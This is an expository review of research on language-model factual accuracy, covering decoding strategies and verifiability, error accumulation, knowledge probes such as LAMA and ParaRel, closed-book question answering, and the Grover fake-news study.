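Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 gives a phrase a higher probability each time it recurs, and that this holds for nearly any phrase, even a random one. After two or three copies, another copy is the most likely continuation, so choosing likely text keeps the phrase repeating.

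People write less predictably than this. Their text has a perplexity of 12.4 rather than 1.5, so they regularly use words to which GPT-2 gives a low probability. The most probable text can be very untypical. If a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, the most probable series of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical series has about 40 tails. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that people also avoid saying the obvious, and therefore doubted that larger models trained on the same word-by-word objective would solve the problem. In a separate test on stories, *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See, Pappu and colleagues, 2019) found that the smallest GPT-2 was almost as repetitive as a model with 45 times less training data.

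Pure sampling avoids loops but sometimes picks words that don't fit. Most tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary are wrong at any given point, and their tiny probabilities add up. If they have a combined probability of 5 percent at each step, a passage of 200 tokens will contain about ten of them. In one of the samples, a "white-bat and umidauda migration" crosses Australia, but there is no such animal as an umidauda.

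Top-k and nucleus sampling both cut off this tail of unlikely words. A fixed k is awkward because the number of sensible next words varies. Hundreds of words can follow "She bought a", but very few can follow "She was born in the United". Nucleus sampling adapts to this, and it scored best (0.97) on a measure that combines human ratings of how typical a text is with the model's probabilities. Top-k sampling with k = 640 came close at 0.94, so cutting off the tail seems to matter more than which of the two methods does it.

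Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero "true probability", meaning its probability in the distribution of human text. The guarantee does not exclude false statements that people write, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

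By late 2019, sampling with a cut-off had become the usual choice for stories, articles and other open-ended writing. OpenAI had used top-k sampling for its GPT-2 showcase. Summarisation and translation systems mostly kept beam search, since a model working from a source text is less likely to get stuck repeating itself.

### The verifiability experiment

Massarelli, Petroni and colleagues (2019), in *How Decoding Strategies Affect the Verifiability of Generated Text*, measured what this choice cost in accuracy. The team, most of whom worked at Facebook AI, published the experiment in November 2019. It worked like this:

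1. The prompts were the titles and first sentences of the 1,000 most visited Wikipedia pages of a year. The team used the 2018 pages to choose settings and the 2017 pages for the test.
2. A language model continued each prompt for 256 tokens, and the team kept the first five sentences.
3. A program replaced pronouns with names, so that each sentence could stand alone.
4. An automatic fact-checker searched Wikipedia for relevant sentences and used an entailment classifier to label each generated sentence as supported, refuted or impossible to settle.

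The team trained its own models, which resembled GPT-2 and had 124 million, 354 million or 1.4 billion parameters. It used four training collections: Wikipedia (about 2 billion words), fiction books (half a billion), a reconstruction of GPT-2's web pages (3 billion) and news articles (16 billion).

"Supported per generation" is the share of all sentences that Wikipedia supports. "Supported per verified" leaves out the sentences that Wikipedia cannot settle:

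supported per verified = supported / (supported + refuted)

If Wikipedia supports two of a text's five sentences, refutes one and doesn't settle the other two, the text scores 40 percent on the first measure and 67 percent on the second. The team averaged these scores over all prompts.

People then checked the continuations of 200 prompts for five of the decoding rules, with five annotations for each. The table gives results for the largest model trained on news.

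| Text | Supported per verified, automatic | Supported per verified, human | Sentences that people marked as repetition | Distinct four-word sequences, relative to Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's own text | 93.0% | not checked | not checked | 100% |
| Top-k sampling | 70.2% | 41.4% | 16.0% | 64.5% |
| Nucleus sampling | 70.8% | not checked | not checked | 61.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 78.7% | 42.2% | 35.6% | 30.3% |
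| Beam search | 84.5% | 64.6% | 38.7% | 26.8% |
| Beam search with blocking | 83.4% | 56.9% | 31.6% | 41.4% |
| Delayed beam search | 79.0% | 50.2% | 25.0% | 50.4% |

In the human check, more than half of the checkable sentences from top-k sampling were false, but annotators marked only 1.4 percent of its sentences as ungrammatical. Beam search raised the share of supported sentences by 23 percentage points with the same model. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token each time, was hardly better than top-k, so beam search's benefit came from comparing whole sentences.

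The gap would probably have been wider with the sampling settings people normally used, such as the k = 40 in OpenAI's showcase. Massarelli and colleagues picked the settings that produced the most distinct supported sentences, k = 2 and p = 0.4. These are close to greedy decoding, and accuracy got worse as k or p increased.

When each statement is counted only once, beam search produced fewer false statements than top-k but about as many supported ones. In the human check, both methods produced about 20 different supported statements per 100 sentences. The published averages imply that top-k also produced roughly 29 different false ones, and beam search roughly 11.

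Beam search also got some credit for copying. The prompt is a true sentence from Wikipedia, so a model that repeats it gets credit for a supported sentence, and even the count without repeats includes the first copy. In an example that the team picked for its repetitiveness, the prompt introduces Princess Margaret as the younger daughter of King George VI, and beam search printed that sentence repeatedly. Top-k sampling wrote that she had married into the royal family in 1939. She was eight or nine that year and had been a member of the family since birth.

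Blocking stops the model from repeating any series of 20 tokens. It made the model reword the sentence about Margaret, changing "younger daughter" to "eldest daughter", which is false. Under this rule, annotators still marked 31.6 percent of sentences as repetition, because small changes in wording often left the meaning the same.

### Why the automatic scores are too high

The automatic scores overstate the models' accuracy because the fact-checker was much better at confirming true sentences than at catching false ones. It confirmed 45.66 percent of the sentences that people judged supported, but caught only 5.78 percent of those they judged refuted. In a text with 50 true sentences and 50 false ones, it would confirm about 23 of the true sentences and catch about 3 of the false ones. The text would score 23/26, or almost 90 percent, when the correct figure is 50 percent.

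The checker was also wrong about roughly half of the sentences it labelled as refuted, which helps explain why Wikipedia's own text scored only 93 percent when checked against Wikipedia. The absolute scores are therefore of little use, but the ranking of the five rules is more reliable because the human and automatic checks produced the same order.

Massarelli and colleagues compared the training collections using their smallest model. Training on news gave the most distinct supported sentences with every rule, but the news collection was also the largest, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of its style from that of its size. Training on Wikipedia gave few supported sentences with any rule, mainly because the model had learned to imitate Wikipedia's lists and wrote long lists of names. The researchers had expected Wikipedia to do well because it was the source of both the prompts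 and the evidence. The model trained on it also had the lowest perplexity of the four (8.3, compared with 12.2 for news).

The trade-off between repetition and accuracy appeared at all three model sizes, so the choice of rule still mattered in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts dealt with famous subjects that any large collection of text covers well, which made accuracy easier to achieve. Prompts from random Wikipedia pages led to fewer supported sentences.

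### Delayed beam search

Based on the experiment, the team proposed a compromise called delayed beam search. For each new sentence, the program picks the first token at random from the 100 most likely, then finishes the sentence using beam search with a width of six.

The idea is that randomness does little harm at the start of a sentence. A sentence about Princess Margaret can reasonably begin with "She", "After" or "Born", and each leads to different text. Randomness is much riskier in the middle of a name or date, where usually only one token is right. When the team sampled more tokens before switching to beam search, the number of supported sentences fell towards the number produced by top-k sampling.

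In the human check, delayed beam search had fewer repeated sentences than beam search (25.0 percent against 38.7). It also had the most distinct supported statements of the five rules, at 23.3 per 100 sentences. But the share of its checkable statements that were supported was 14 points lower than for beam search. The text about Princess Margaret correctly gave her marriage to Antony Armstrong-Jones in 1960 and their divorce in 1978, but then added a marriage to Peter Townsend that never happened. Factual-nucleus sampling, a rule from 2022, uses a similar idea and narrows the nucleus as each sentence goes on.

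### How errors add up over a passage

Readers often need to rely on a whole passage. If each claim is true with probability a and errors are independent, a passage of n claims has no errors with probability aⁿ. For ten claims that are each 95 percent likely to be true, that probability is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so about four passages in ten contain at least one error. With 20 claims, the chance of an error-free passage drops to 36 percent. To get all ten claims right 95 percent of the time, a model would need to be about 99.5 percent accurate on each.

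Some critics have applied the same formula to tokens. With an error rate of 1 percent per token, only 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37 percent of 100-token texts would be correct, and long texts would be hopeless. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces this argument to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, and objects that errors gather at a small number of key tokens. It replaces the single rate with two:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

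Here n is the number of tokens, k is the number of key tokens, and e_key and e_non are the error rates of key tokens and all other tokens. If ten tokens in a hundred have an error rate of 1 percent and the rest have an error rate of 0.01 percent, the chance of a correct text is 90 percent. If all hundred had an error rate of 1 percent, it would be 37 percent. Counting claims instead of tokens avoids most of this problem, but claims aren't independent either.

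Errors cluster partly because some subjects are harder than others. If a model is 99 percent accurate on half of its subjects and 91 percent on the rest, its average is still 95 percent, but 65 percent of its ten-claim passages are free of errors, compared with 60 percent if it were equally accurate on every subject. The passages that do have errors contain more of them on average.

An early mistake can also cause later ones. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that the models often answered wrongly and then supported with a false explanation. When shown their own false claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent, so the false explanations did not come only from missing knowledge. Both models are now old, and the questions were designed to produce this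 effect.

In ordinary biographies, one error seems to have little effect on the accuracy of what follows. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write biographies of 183 people. They found only a slight correlation (about 0.1) between errors in neighbouring claims and none over longer distances. They also falsified the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. The accuracy of the next sentence fell from 92.0 to 91.5 percent, while the accuracy of all the text after the first sentence rose from 90.8 to 91.2 percent. This is a mild test, though, because a wrong date of birth has little bearing on an actor's films.

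Accuracy fell with length, from 94.5 percent in 100-word biographies to 90.5 percent in 500-word ones. Zhao and colleagues attribute this mainly to GPT-4o using up its most reliable facts, because accuracy dropped more when the text stayed on one topic than when it covered several. The formula aⁿ therefore gives too high a result for longer texts if a is measured on short ones.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) reports that in Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one, and that this ratio increased with model size. The title makes this sound worse than it is, because the largest model was more accurate than the smallest in both situations. After a supported claim, the risk of an unsupported one fell from 74 percent in the smallest model to 29 percent in the largest.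 Multiplying by the ratios gives a risk after an unsupported claim of about 80 percent in the smallest and 50 percent in the largest. The ratio grew because the risk fell more after supported claims than after unsupported ones. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a small company.

Even with a ratio of 1.71, the chance that a passage of ten claims is error-free rises only from 60 to 61 percent if the average accuracy stays at 95 percent. Differences between subjects and the decline in accuracy with length matter more.

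### Sampling temperature in tests from 2025 and 2026

Users of current models rarely choose between beam search and top-k, but many programs let them set the temperature, and they are often advised to set it to 0 for factual work. Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, tested five models on trivia and other questions without giving them documents to consult. They raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0 and ran each question ten times per setting. Accuracy fell as the temperature rose in every model, though less in larger ones. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters lost over 60 percent of their accuracy in some cases.

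The study by Fastowski and colleagues exaggerates the benefit of a low temperature because it kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly at temperature 0. Raising the temperature could therefore make answers worse but could almost never improve them. The study would have excluded the question about Clara Hobbs, whose birth year greedy decoding always gets wrong and sampling sometimes gets right.

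In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested how accurately 35 open models answered questions from supplied documents at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 percent of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware. The differences were small, with a median gap of about 2 points between a model's best and worst temperatures on the shortest documents. The gap between the best and worst models was over 70 points.

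Temperature 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 47 percent of combinations, compared with the quarter or so expected if temperature made no difference. Roig, who works for a company that sells AI software to businesses, also warns that temperature 0 can increase fabrication, because one of the three higher settings gave the lowest rate in the other 53 percent. A better argument against temperature 0 is that it still causes the loops seen in 2019. With long documents, models at temperature 0 were more likely to generate text without end, in one case at 48 times the rate at temperature 1.

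*Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that temperature had almost no effect on how well models answered factual questions from memory. Its 1,094 questions cover facts on which reliable sources disagree, such as whether Frederick Douglass was born in 1817 or 1818, and a complete answer has to give both versions. Between temperatures 0 and 1, the share of complete answers from four open models changed by at most 0.46 percentage points and the share of failed answers by at most 1.4 points, with no consistent direction. These models were much larger than those of 2019, and the usual settings for some of them also cut off unlikely tokens, which limits the harm that a temperature of 1 can do.

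## Which facts the models had learned and how consistent their answers were

A better decoding rule can't supply a fact that the model never learned. From 2019 onwards, researchers tested which facts models had stored in their parameters by having them fill in blanks in sentences and answer quiz questions without consulting any documents. Others reworded the sentences and found that the models no longer gave many of the right answers.

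### Facts as fill-in-the-blank sentences

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, built a test called LAMA from about 51,000 facts, most of them from Wikidata. They wrote one template for each relation, such as "[subject] was born in [object]", filled in the subject and left the object blank. The model ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. An item scored 1 if the right word came first and 0 otherwise. To keep the scoring simple, the team used only facts whose answer is a single token.

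BERT, which learns by predicting missing words from the text on both sides of them, did best. The team left out GPT-2, which uses only the text before a word, because OpenAI had not yet released the full model.

One item is "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___", and the answer is Florence. The larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, gave Rome and Florence a probability of about 17 percent each and Naples 15 percent, followed by Milan and Bologna. Rome ranked just ahead of Florence, so the item scored 0. All five guesses are Italian cities, and the name alone could have been enough to narrow the guesses to Italy.

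The table compares BERT with a program that ignores the subject and always gives the commonest answer for the relation.

| Kind of fact | BERT-large | Commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| One answer for each subject, and the reverse (capital of) | 74.5% | 1.8% |
| One answer that many subjects share (official language) | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Several right answers (diplomatic relations with) | 24.3% | 22.0% |
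| Place of birth, from a separate collection | 16.1% | 4.6% |
| Date of birth, from the same collection | 1.4% | 1.9% |

BERT had clearly learned capitals. On dates of birth, it did no better than a program that gives everybody the same year.

Petroni and colleagues were still impressed, with some reason. Over all the Wikidata relations, BERT averaged 32.3 percent, close to the 33.8 percent of a database that another program had extracted from sentences known to contain the facts. The right word was among BERT's top ten in about 60 percent of cases. They also argued that LAMA gives a lower bound on what a model has learned, because a different template sometimes works better. But they warned that a right answer may only reflect which words often appear together. BERT completed "JDK is developed by" with IBM, Intel and Microsoft, all names likely to appear near that of a software product,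 although JDK is a programming toolkit from Oracle.

### Quiz questions without documents

In closed-book question answering, a model gets a question but no text in which to look up the answer. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 this way on Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries with answers from Wikipedia. GPT-2 got 4.1 percent right, and its smallest version got about 0.8 percent. A program that gives one stock answer for each type of question, such as "who" or "where", gets 1.0 percent. The questions are hard to answer from memory, and Radford himself got only 14 right out of the 100 he tried.

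The probabilities GPT-2 assigned to its answers were much more reliable than the answers themselves. On the 1 percent of questions where it was most confident, it got 63.1 percent right. Radford and colleagues list its 30 most confident answers, of which 22 are correct. The average probability on that list is 59 percent, so GPT-2 was slightly underconfident, though with only 30 answers this could easily be chance. Several of the wrong answers come from the right subject, as did the errors in the sample about Muslim Spain. For example, GPT-2 answered that Peter Dinklage plays Ser Davos in *Game of Thrones* (he plays Tyrion Lannister) and that Arnold Schwarzenegger plays John Connor in *The Terminator*.

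A year later, Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, got far higher scores with T5, a Google model that learns by filling in missing stretches of text. They fine-tuned it, training it further on thousands of questions and answers from the same collections as the test questions. They also gave some versions extra training in restoring names and dates blanked out of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, was not fine-tuned. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on the model, reports its scores with no examples in the input and with 64 examples. TriviaQA, the other collection in the table, consists of questions from quiz websites.

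| Model | Parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 4.1% | not tested |
| T5, smallest tested | 220 million | 25.9% | 29.1% |
| T5, largest | 11 billion | 32.6% | 50.1% |
| T5, largest, with names and dates | 11 billion | 34.8% | 60.5% |
| GPT-3, no examples | 175 billion | 14.6% | 64.3% |
| GPT-3, 64 examples | 175 billion | 29.9% | 71.2% |

Larger models did better within each family. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports the longest series, for Gopher and the smaller models in its family. With 64 examples, the score on Natural Questions rose from 0.8 percent at 44 million parameters to 16.5 percent at 7.1 billion and 28.2 percent at 280 billion. The last increase, to about 40 times as many parameters, added about 12 percentage points.

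Exact matching makes all these scores too low. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 of T5's answers that the scoring program had marked wrong and judged 40 of them correct. Some were only phrased differently, while others were right answers missing from the official list. Another 17 questions had no clear answer unless one knew when they were asked. With these corrections, T5's score on Natural Questions rises to 57.8 percent. The remaining 93 answers were wrong, and Roberts and colleagues acknowledged that T5 "hallucinates realistic-looking answers when it is unsure". They added that the training objective does not guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

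### Overlap between training text and test questions

The smallest T5 in the table scored almost as well on Natural Questions as GPT-3, which has about 800 times as many parameters. The questions used to fine-tune T5 explain much of this result.

In *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020) compared 1,000 test questions from each collection with the training questions. About a third of the test questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA had a duplicate in the training set, usually with one or two words changed. For example, the test set has "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and the training set has "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

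They then scored a version of the largest T5 that had trained on slightly more questions and got 36.6 percent overall on Natural Questions. It answered 77.2 percent of the duplicated questions correctly, 22.2 percent of those where only the answer had occurred in training, and 9.4 percent of those where neither had. Weighting these scores by the size of each group suggests that about seven in ten of T5's correct answers were to duplicated questions, and that it would score only about 15 percent on the rest.

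A program that just finds the most similar training question and repeats its answer scored 26.7 percent, slightly more than the smallest T5. I therefore read T5's results on Natural Questions partly as a measure of how well it memorised the training questions. Memorisation may not explain all of the difference between questions with and without overlap, because those without overlap also have fewer common answers, such as countries, which probably makes them harder.

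This problem doesn't affect GPT-2 and GPT-3 in the same way, since nobody fine-tuned them on these questions. Their training text may still have included the questions with answers, whereas a closed-book test assumes that a model learned the facts from text such as articles. Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text for eight-word runs from the test data and found none of the 30 questions GPT-2 answered most confidently. This search can't detect close paraphrases, such as the two questions about *A Goofy Movie*, which share a run of only six words.

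GPT-3's training text was much larger and included Wikipedia. OpenAI skipped several language-modelling tests because the training text contained them. TriviaQA's questions come from quiz websites, so some of them may well have been in the training text too, which would help explain why GPT-3 beat T5 on TriviaQA but not on Natural Questions. OpenAI suggested a different reason, that Natural Questions tests very fine-grained knowledge of Wikipedia. Both explanations could be true, and the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

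### Why rare facts fail first

Dante and Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were both born in Florence. Many web pages mention Dante together with the city, but few mention Conti, a Baroque composer. The training loss adds up over every token in the text, so text linking Dante to Florence contributes more to it than text about Conti.

Suppose that learning where a person was born raises the model's probability for "Florence" from 0.17 to 0.90. That reduces the loss by about 1.7 each time the word comes up in such a sentence. For a fact with 10,000 mentions the total reduction is about 17,000, and for one with ten mentions it is 17. All facts share the same parameters, so training mostly shapes them to fit the frequent ones. (The numbers are invented, like those for Canberra.)

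In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy varied with the number of relevant training documents, using models whose training text was public. For each quiz question, a program counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest model, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25 percent of TriviaQA questions that had around ten such documents and over 55 percent of those that had around 10,000.

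The count is rough. The team read one document for each of 300 questions, and only a third contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 percent contained something relevant. This noise may make the dependence on frequency look weaker than it is.

The team tested in two ways whether rare questions were simply harder. People who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the rare questions, while the models did worst on them. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents that matched a selected set of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that originally had many matching documents and hardly changed on the rare ones, which the model had mostly got wrong anyway. The retraining is much better evidence than the correlation, because the questions stayed the same and only the training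 text changed.

Accuracy on rare facts also improved with model size, but slowly. BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents rose by a roughly constant number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Kandpal and colleagues extended this trend to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people or a strong system with access to documents. They give one quadrillion (10¹⁵) parameters in their introduction and over one quintillion (10¹⁸) in their analysis. I wouldn't rely on either figure, since both are thousands of times larger than any model used to establish the trend.

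The forecast also assumes that later models will use their parameters as BLOOM did. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that a model with 13 billion parameters was competitive with GPT-3 on closed-book questions, so how much a model can recall doesn't depend on size alone. More text of the same kind would help less than one might hope, because the collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared mostly have the same common facts and the same rare ones. Giving the model a relevant document helped most on questions about rare facts.

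*Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) still describes rare knowledge as an open problem, years after these models were released. Facts that occur only once in the training text also have a special role in the statistical theory of why errors persist.

### Negated sentences and misleading words

A correct answer on LAMA shows that the model links a subject with an object. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether the model also considers the rest of the sentence by adding "not" to the LAMA templates and comparing the answers.

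BERT completed "Birds can ___" with "fly" at a probability of about 61 percent. For "Birds cannot ___", it also predicted "fly", at about 74 percent. It filled in "dog" both in a sentence about what a beagle is and in one about what a beagle is not. It did better with "Lexus is not owned by ___", where the negation changed its answer from Toyota to Ferrari.

Kassner and Schütze conclude that such models do not distinguish negated sentences from positive ones, but their figures for BERT are less extreme. The larger version gave the same top answer with and without "not" in 45 percent of cases for relations in which many subjects share one answer, and in no more than 54 percent for any group of facts. ELMo, an older model, reached 89 percent. They also report that adding "not" barely changed the full rankings of candidate words, but two rankings of a whole vocabulary will usually look alike.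 To check for this, they compared sentences about different people, such as Einstein and Newton. In most groups, changing the person altered the ranking more than adding "not" did.

The models probably handled negation badly because people seldom write down what is not the case, so the training text offers few examples. To test this, Kassner and Schütze trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences, half of them negated. It reproduced about 90 percent of the sentences it had seen, but got only about 20 percent right when it had to infer that something "is not bad" from having read that it "is good". After they fine-tuned it on sentences labelled true or false, it classified new ones perfectly. This type of network can therefore learn negation, but it did not learn it from predicting missing words.

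In another experiment, they put an extra word in front of sentences that BERT had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT assigned "talk" a probability of about 82 percent. On about 7,000 Wikidata facts, 78 percent of the answers stayed correct when the extra word was random, but only 40 percent did when it was a wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly. With such wrong answers, the share fell to 0.5 percent for 386 birthplaces, and putting 20 neutral sentences such as "Good to know." between the extra word and the sentence to be completed raised it only to 1.6 percent.

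The birthplace result probably looks so extreme because BERT's lead for the right city was often small. For Conti, a slight push in either direction would change the answer. Repeating the stray word also makes sense as prediction, since a word that has just appeared in a text is more likely to appear again. Kassner and Schütze expect a person to ignore the stray word and say what they know, but a model trained on ordinary text has learned that earlier words are usually relevant.

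### The same question in different words

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether models give the same answer when a query is reworded without changing its meaning. Their test, ParaRel, has 328 templates for 38 relations, an average of almost nine ways to express each. For relations that allow only one right answer, they compared every pair of templates for the relation and measured consistency as the share of pairs for which the model gives the same answer.

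The following table shows three of their examples, all from BERT-large. With three wordings there are three pairs to compare.

| Subject | Answers to three wordings | Pairs that agree | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace of Adriaan Pauw | Amsterdam, Madagascar, Luxembourg | 0 of 3 | Amsterdam |
| Maker of the Nissan Livina Geniss | Nissan, Renault, Renault | 1 of 3 | Nissan |
| Developer of Yahoo! Messenger | Microsoft, Microsoft, Microsoft | 3 of 3 | Yahoo |

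The product names contain the right answers to the last two questions. For the Dutch statesman Pauw, BERT completed "was born in" with Amsterdam and "is native to" with Madagascar.

BERT-large was the most consistent of the models, at 61.1 percent. It reached 92 percent on capitals but only 44 percent on who owns what. The model had to choose from a short list of suitable answers (only places for a birthplace, for example), which makes these scores generous. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), which revised ParaRel, kept these lists. But the scoring is also strict, because two answers count as consistent only if they name the same thing, even though Elazar and colleagues don't regard a city and its country as contradictory answers.

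BERT-large got 48.1 percent of the facts right with the standard LAMA wording. It got 65.7 percent right with at least one wording, which supports the claim that LAMA underestimates what a model has stored, although several attempts at choosing from a short list of answers also produce some lucky guesses. It got only 29.5 percent right with every wording. A program that always gives the most common answer would get 23.1 percent by that strict standard, because its answers never depend on the wording.

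The larger version of each model was more consistent than the smaller one, but more training text didn't always help. RoBERTa, which resembles BERT but was trained on much more text from outside Wikipedia, scored only 56.3 percent for consistency in its large version. Elazar and colleagues suspect that the additional text contradicted some of the facts or crowded them out.

The researchers also tried to train consistency by adding a penalty to BERT's loss whenever two wordings of the same fact produced different probabilities. In the smaller BERT, consistency rose from 58.2 to 64.0 percent and accuracy rose by about two points. When they removed the ordinary word-prediction loss, consistency rose to 80.8 percent but accuracy fell to 16.9 percent, because matching answers lowered the penalty even when they were wrong.

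The models tested in ParaRel all have at most a few hundred million parameters and fill in blanks rather than write text. Their scores show how such models behaved in 2021 and can't be used to estimate how GPT-3 or the chatbots of 2026 would perform.

### Paraphrases, repeated draws and contradictions within a text

ParaRel measures how consistently a model answers paraphrases of the same question. The model always gives its most probable answer, so if BERT answers Amsterdam to one wording and Madagascar to another, the difference must come from the wording.

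A program that samples its answers can also give different answers to the same question. The chance that two samples agree is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the possible answers. With BERT's probabilities for Conti's birthplace, two samples would name the same city about one time in ten. The highest probability GPT-2 assigned to an answer on Natural Questions was 83.4 percent, for Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, and even there two samples would agree only about 70 percent of the time. Greedy decoding removes these disagreements, but for Conti it would repeat the wrong answer, "Rome", every time.

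In tests by Pan and colleagues, average accuracy hardly changed with temperature, but the answers to individual questions could still have changed, with about as many becoming right as becoming wrong. Detecting this kind of inconsistency requires asking the same question many times, as the British fact-checking charity Full Fact later did with chatbots.

A model can also contradict itself within one text because it fails to use its earlier statement, which is part of its input. GPT-2 did this when it contradicted itself about the unicorns' horns, so that error doesn't depend on whether the model had stored any facts about unicorns. Agreement within a text is weak evidence of knowledge, because earlier text can strongly influence a later answer, as Kassner and Schütze's tests with misleading words show. A model that has once written "Rome" may repeat it only because the word is already in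 the text.

### Producing a sentence and holding a belief

Petroni and colleagues define knowing a fact as filling in the blank correctly. This makes scoring easy, but it is a much weaker condition than what people usually mean by believing something. A model can produce "Adriaan Pauw was born in Amsterdam" because the words fit together, or because it has read that exact sentence.

Evidence that a model believes Pauw was born in Amsterdam would have to come from many connected answers. The model should name Amsterdam however the question is worded, reject the statement that he was not born there, and conclude that he was born in the Netherlands. It should keep its answer when an irrelevant word comes before the question, and change it when given good evidence against it. Its answers also have to depend on the person, because a program that gives Amsterdam as everybody's birthplace would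 be consistent without believing anything about Pauw.

By these standards, BERT had few beliefs about the facts in LAMA. It gave the right answer under every rewording for 29.5 percent of the facts, only about six points more than it would have scored by always giving the most common answer, and it would presumably fail the negation test on some of those. But failing these tests doesn't prove that a model has stored nothing. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that BART, a model similar to T5, had trouble both retaining details and using what it had retained to answer questions.

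Elazar and colleagues also examined the numbers BERT computes at the position of the blank. If these mainly represented knowledge about a country, sentences about the same country should produce similar numbers whatever their wording. Instead, the numbers grouped mostly by template, even for capitals, which BERT usually got right. What BERT had learned about a particular country therefore made up only a small part of what it computed.

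## Machine-written news and posts in 2019 and 2020 and how readers judged them

A program can mark quiz answers against known ones, but someone reading a news story usually has nothing to compare it with. From 2019, researchers showed machine-written stories to ordinary readers and asked how credible the stories seemed or whether a person had written them. Other people published generated text online, sometimes without telling readers that a machine had written it.

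### Grover's articles from a headline

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built Grover (Generating aRticles by Only Viewing mEtadata Records) to find out what a propagandist could do with a model like GPT-2. The largest version has the same design and size as GPT-2, but was trained on 120 gigabytes of news from 5,000 sites indexed by Google News.

Grover treats an article as five fields: the website, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. During training, it learned to predict a randomly chosen group of each article's fields from the rest, so it can fill in any missing field. To fake an article, a user enters a website, a date and a headline. Grover writes the body in that site's style, adds an author if asked, and can then rewrite the headline to suit the body.

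A headline gives the topic of an article but very few of its facts. Grover had no documents from which to take the names, figures and quotations. It couldn't have learned about the events in training either, because its training text ended in March 2019 and the test articles came from April. The headline and other metadata helped surprisingly little. They lowered Grover's perplexity on the article body by 0.6 to 0.9 points, to 8.7 for the largest version, which reduced the loss by only about 3 or 4 percent. Much of the remaining uncertainty is about wording, but the rest is about what happened, and Grover chooses both by sampling likely tokens.

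One test headline, from the Guardian, was "Timing of May's 'festival of Britain' risks Irish anger". According to the real article, Theresa May, then prime minister, had planned a festival for 2022, the centenary of Ireland's partition and civil war. Grover turned the festival into a conference about trade and never mentioned the centenary. It placed the conference on Monday 29 April, "the day before the EU's 2019 budget is agreed", but two sentences later put the budget decision in mid-October. It also described Tom Pursglove, who had co-founded a campaign to leave the EU, as an MP working to prevent Brexit. Readers gave Grover's article 3.0 out of 3 for both style and content.

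These scores come from a larger test with 100 articles in each of four groups: news by journalists, news by Grover, propaganda by people and propaganda by Grover. Grover generated its articles from the metadata of the human-written ones. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each article from 1 to 3. The table gives the results for propaganda, including one article against adding fluoride to drinking water.

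| Propaganda, scores out of 3 | Written by people | Written by Grover |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness, average | 2.19 | 2.42 |
| Match between article and headline, average | 2.85 | 2.64 |
| Fluoride article, content | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Fluoride article, trustworthiness | 1.7 | 2.7 |

Readers rated Grover's propaganda above human-written propaganda, but they rated journalists' ordinary news articles above Grover's. The propaganda result is therefore less alarming than it sounds. The human-written propaganda came from sites such as Infowars and Natural News, whose style puts many readers off, and Grover's articles on the same subjects read more like a newspaper's.

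Grover's rewrite of a Natural News article on fluoride, in the style of the Huffington Post, contained factual errors. It credited the US Geological Survey with a study in which fluoridation raised tooth decay by 45 percent in Arizona. It dated the start of fluoridation there to 1942, but the first American city to fluoridate its water, Grand Rapids in Michigan, did so in 1945. The article also warned about "the fluoride vaccine" and repeated one long sentence within a paragraph.

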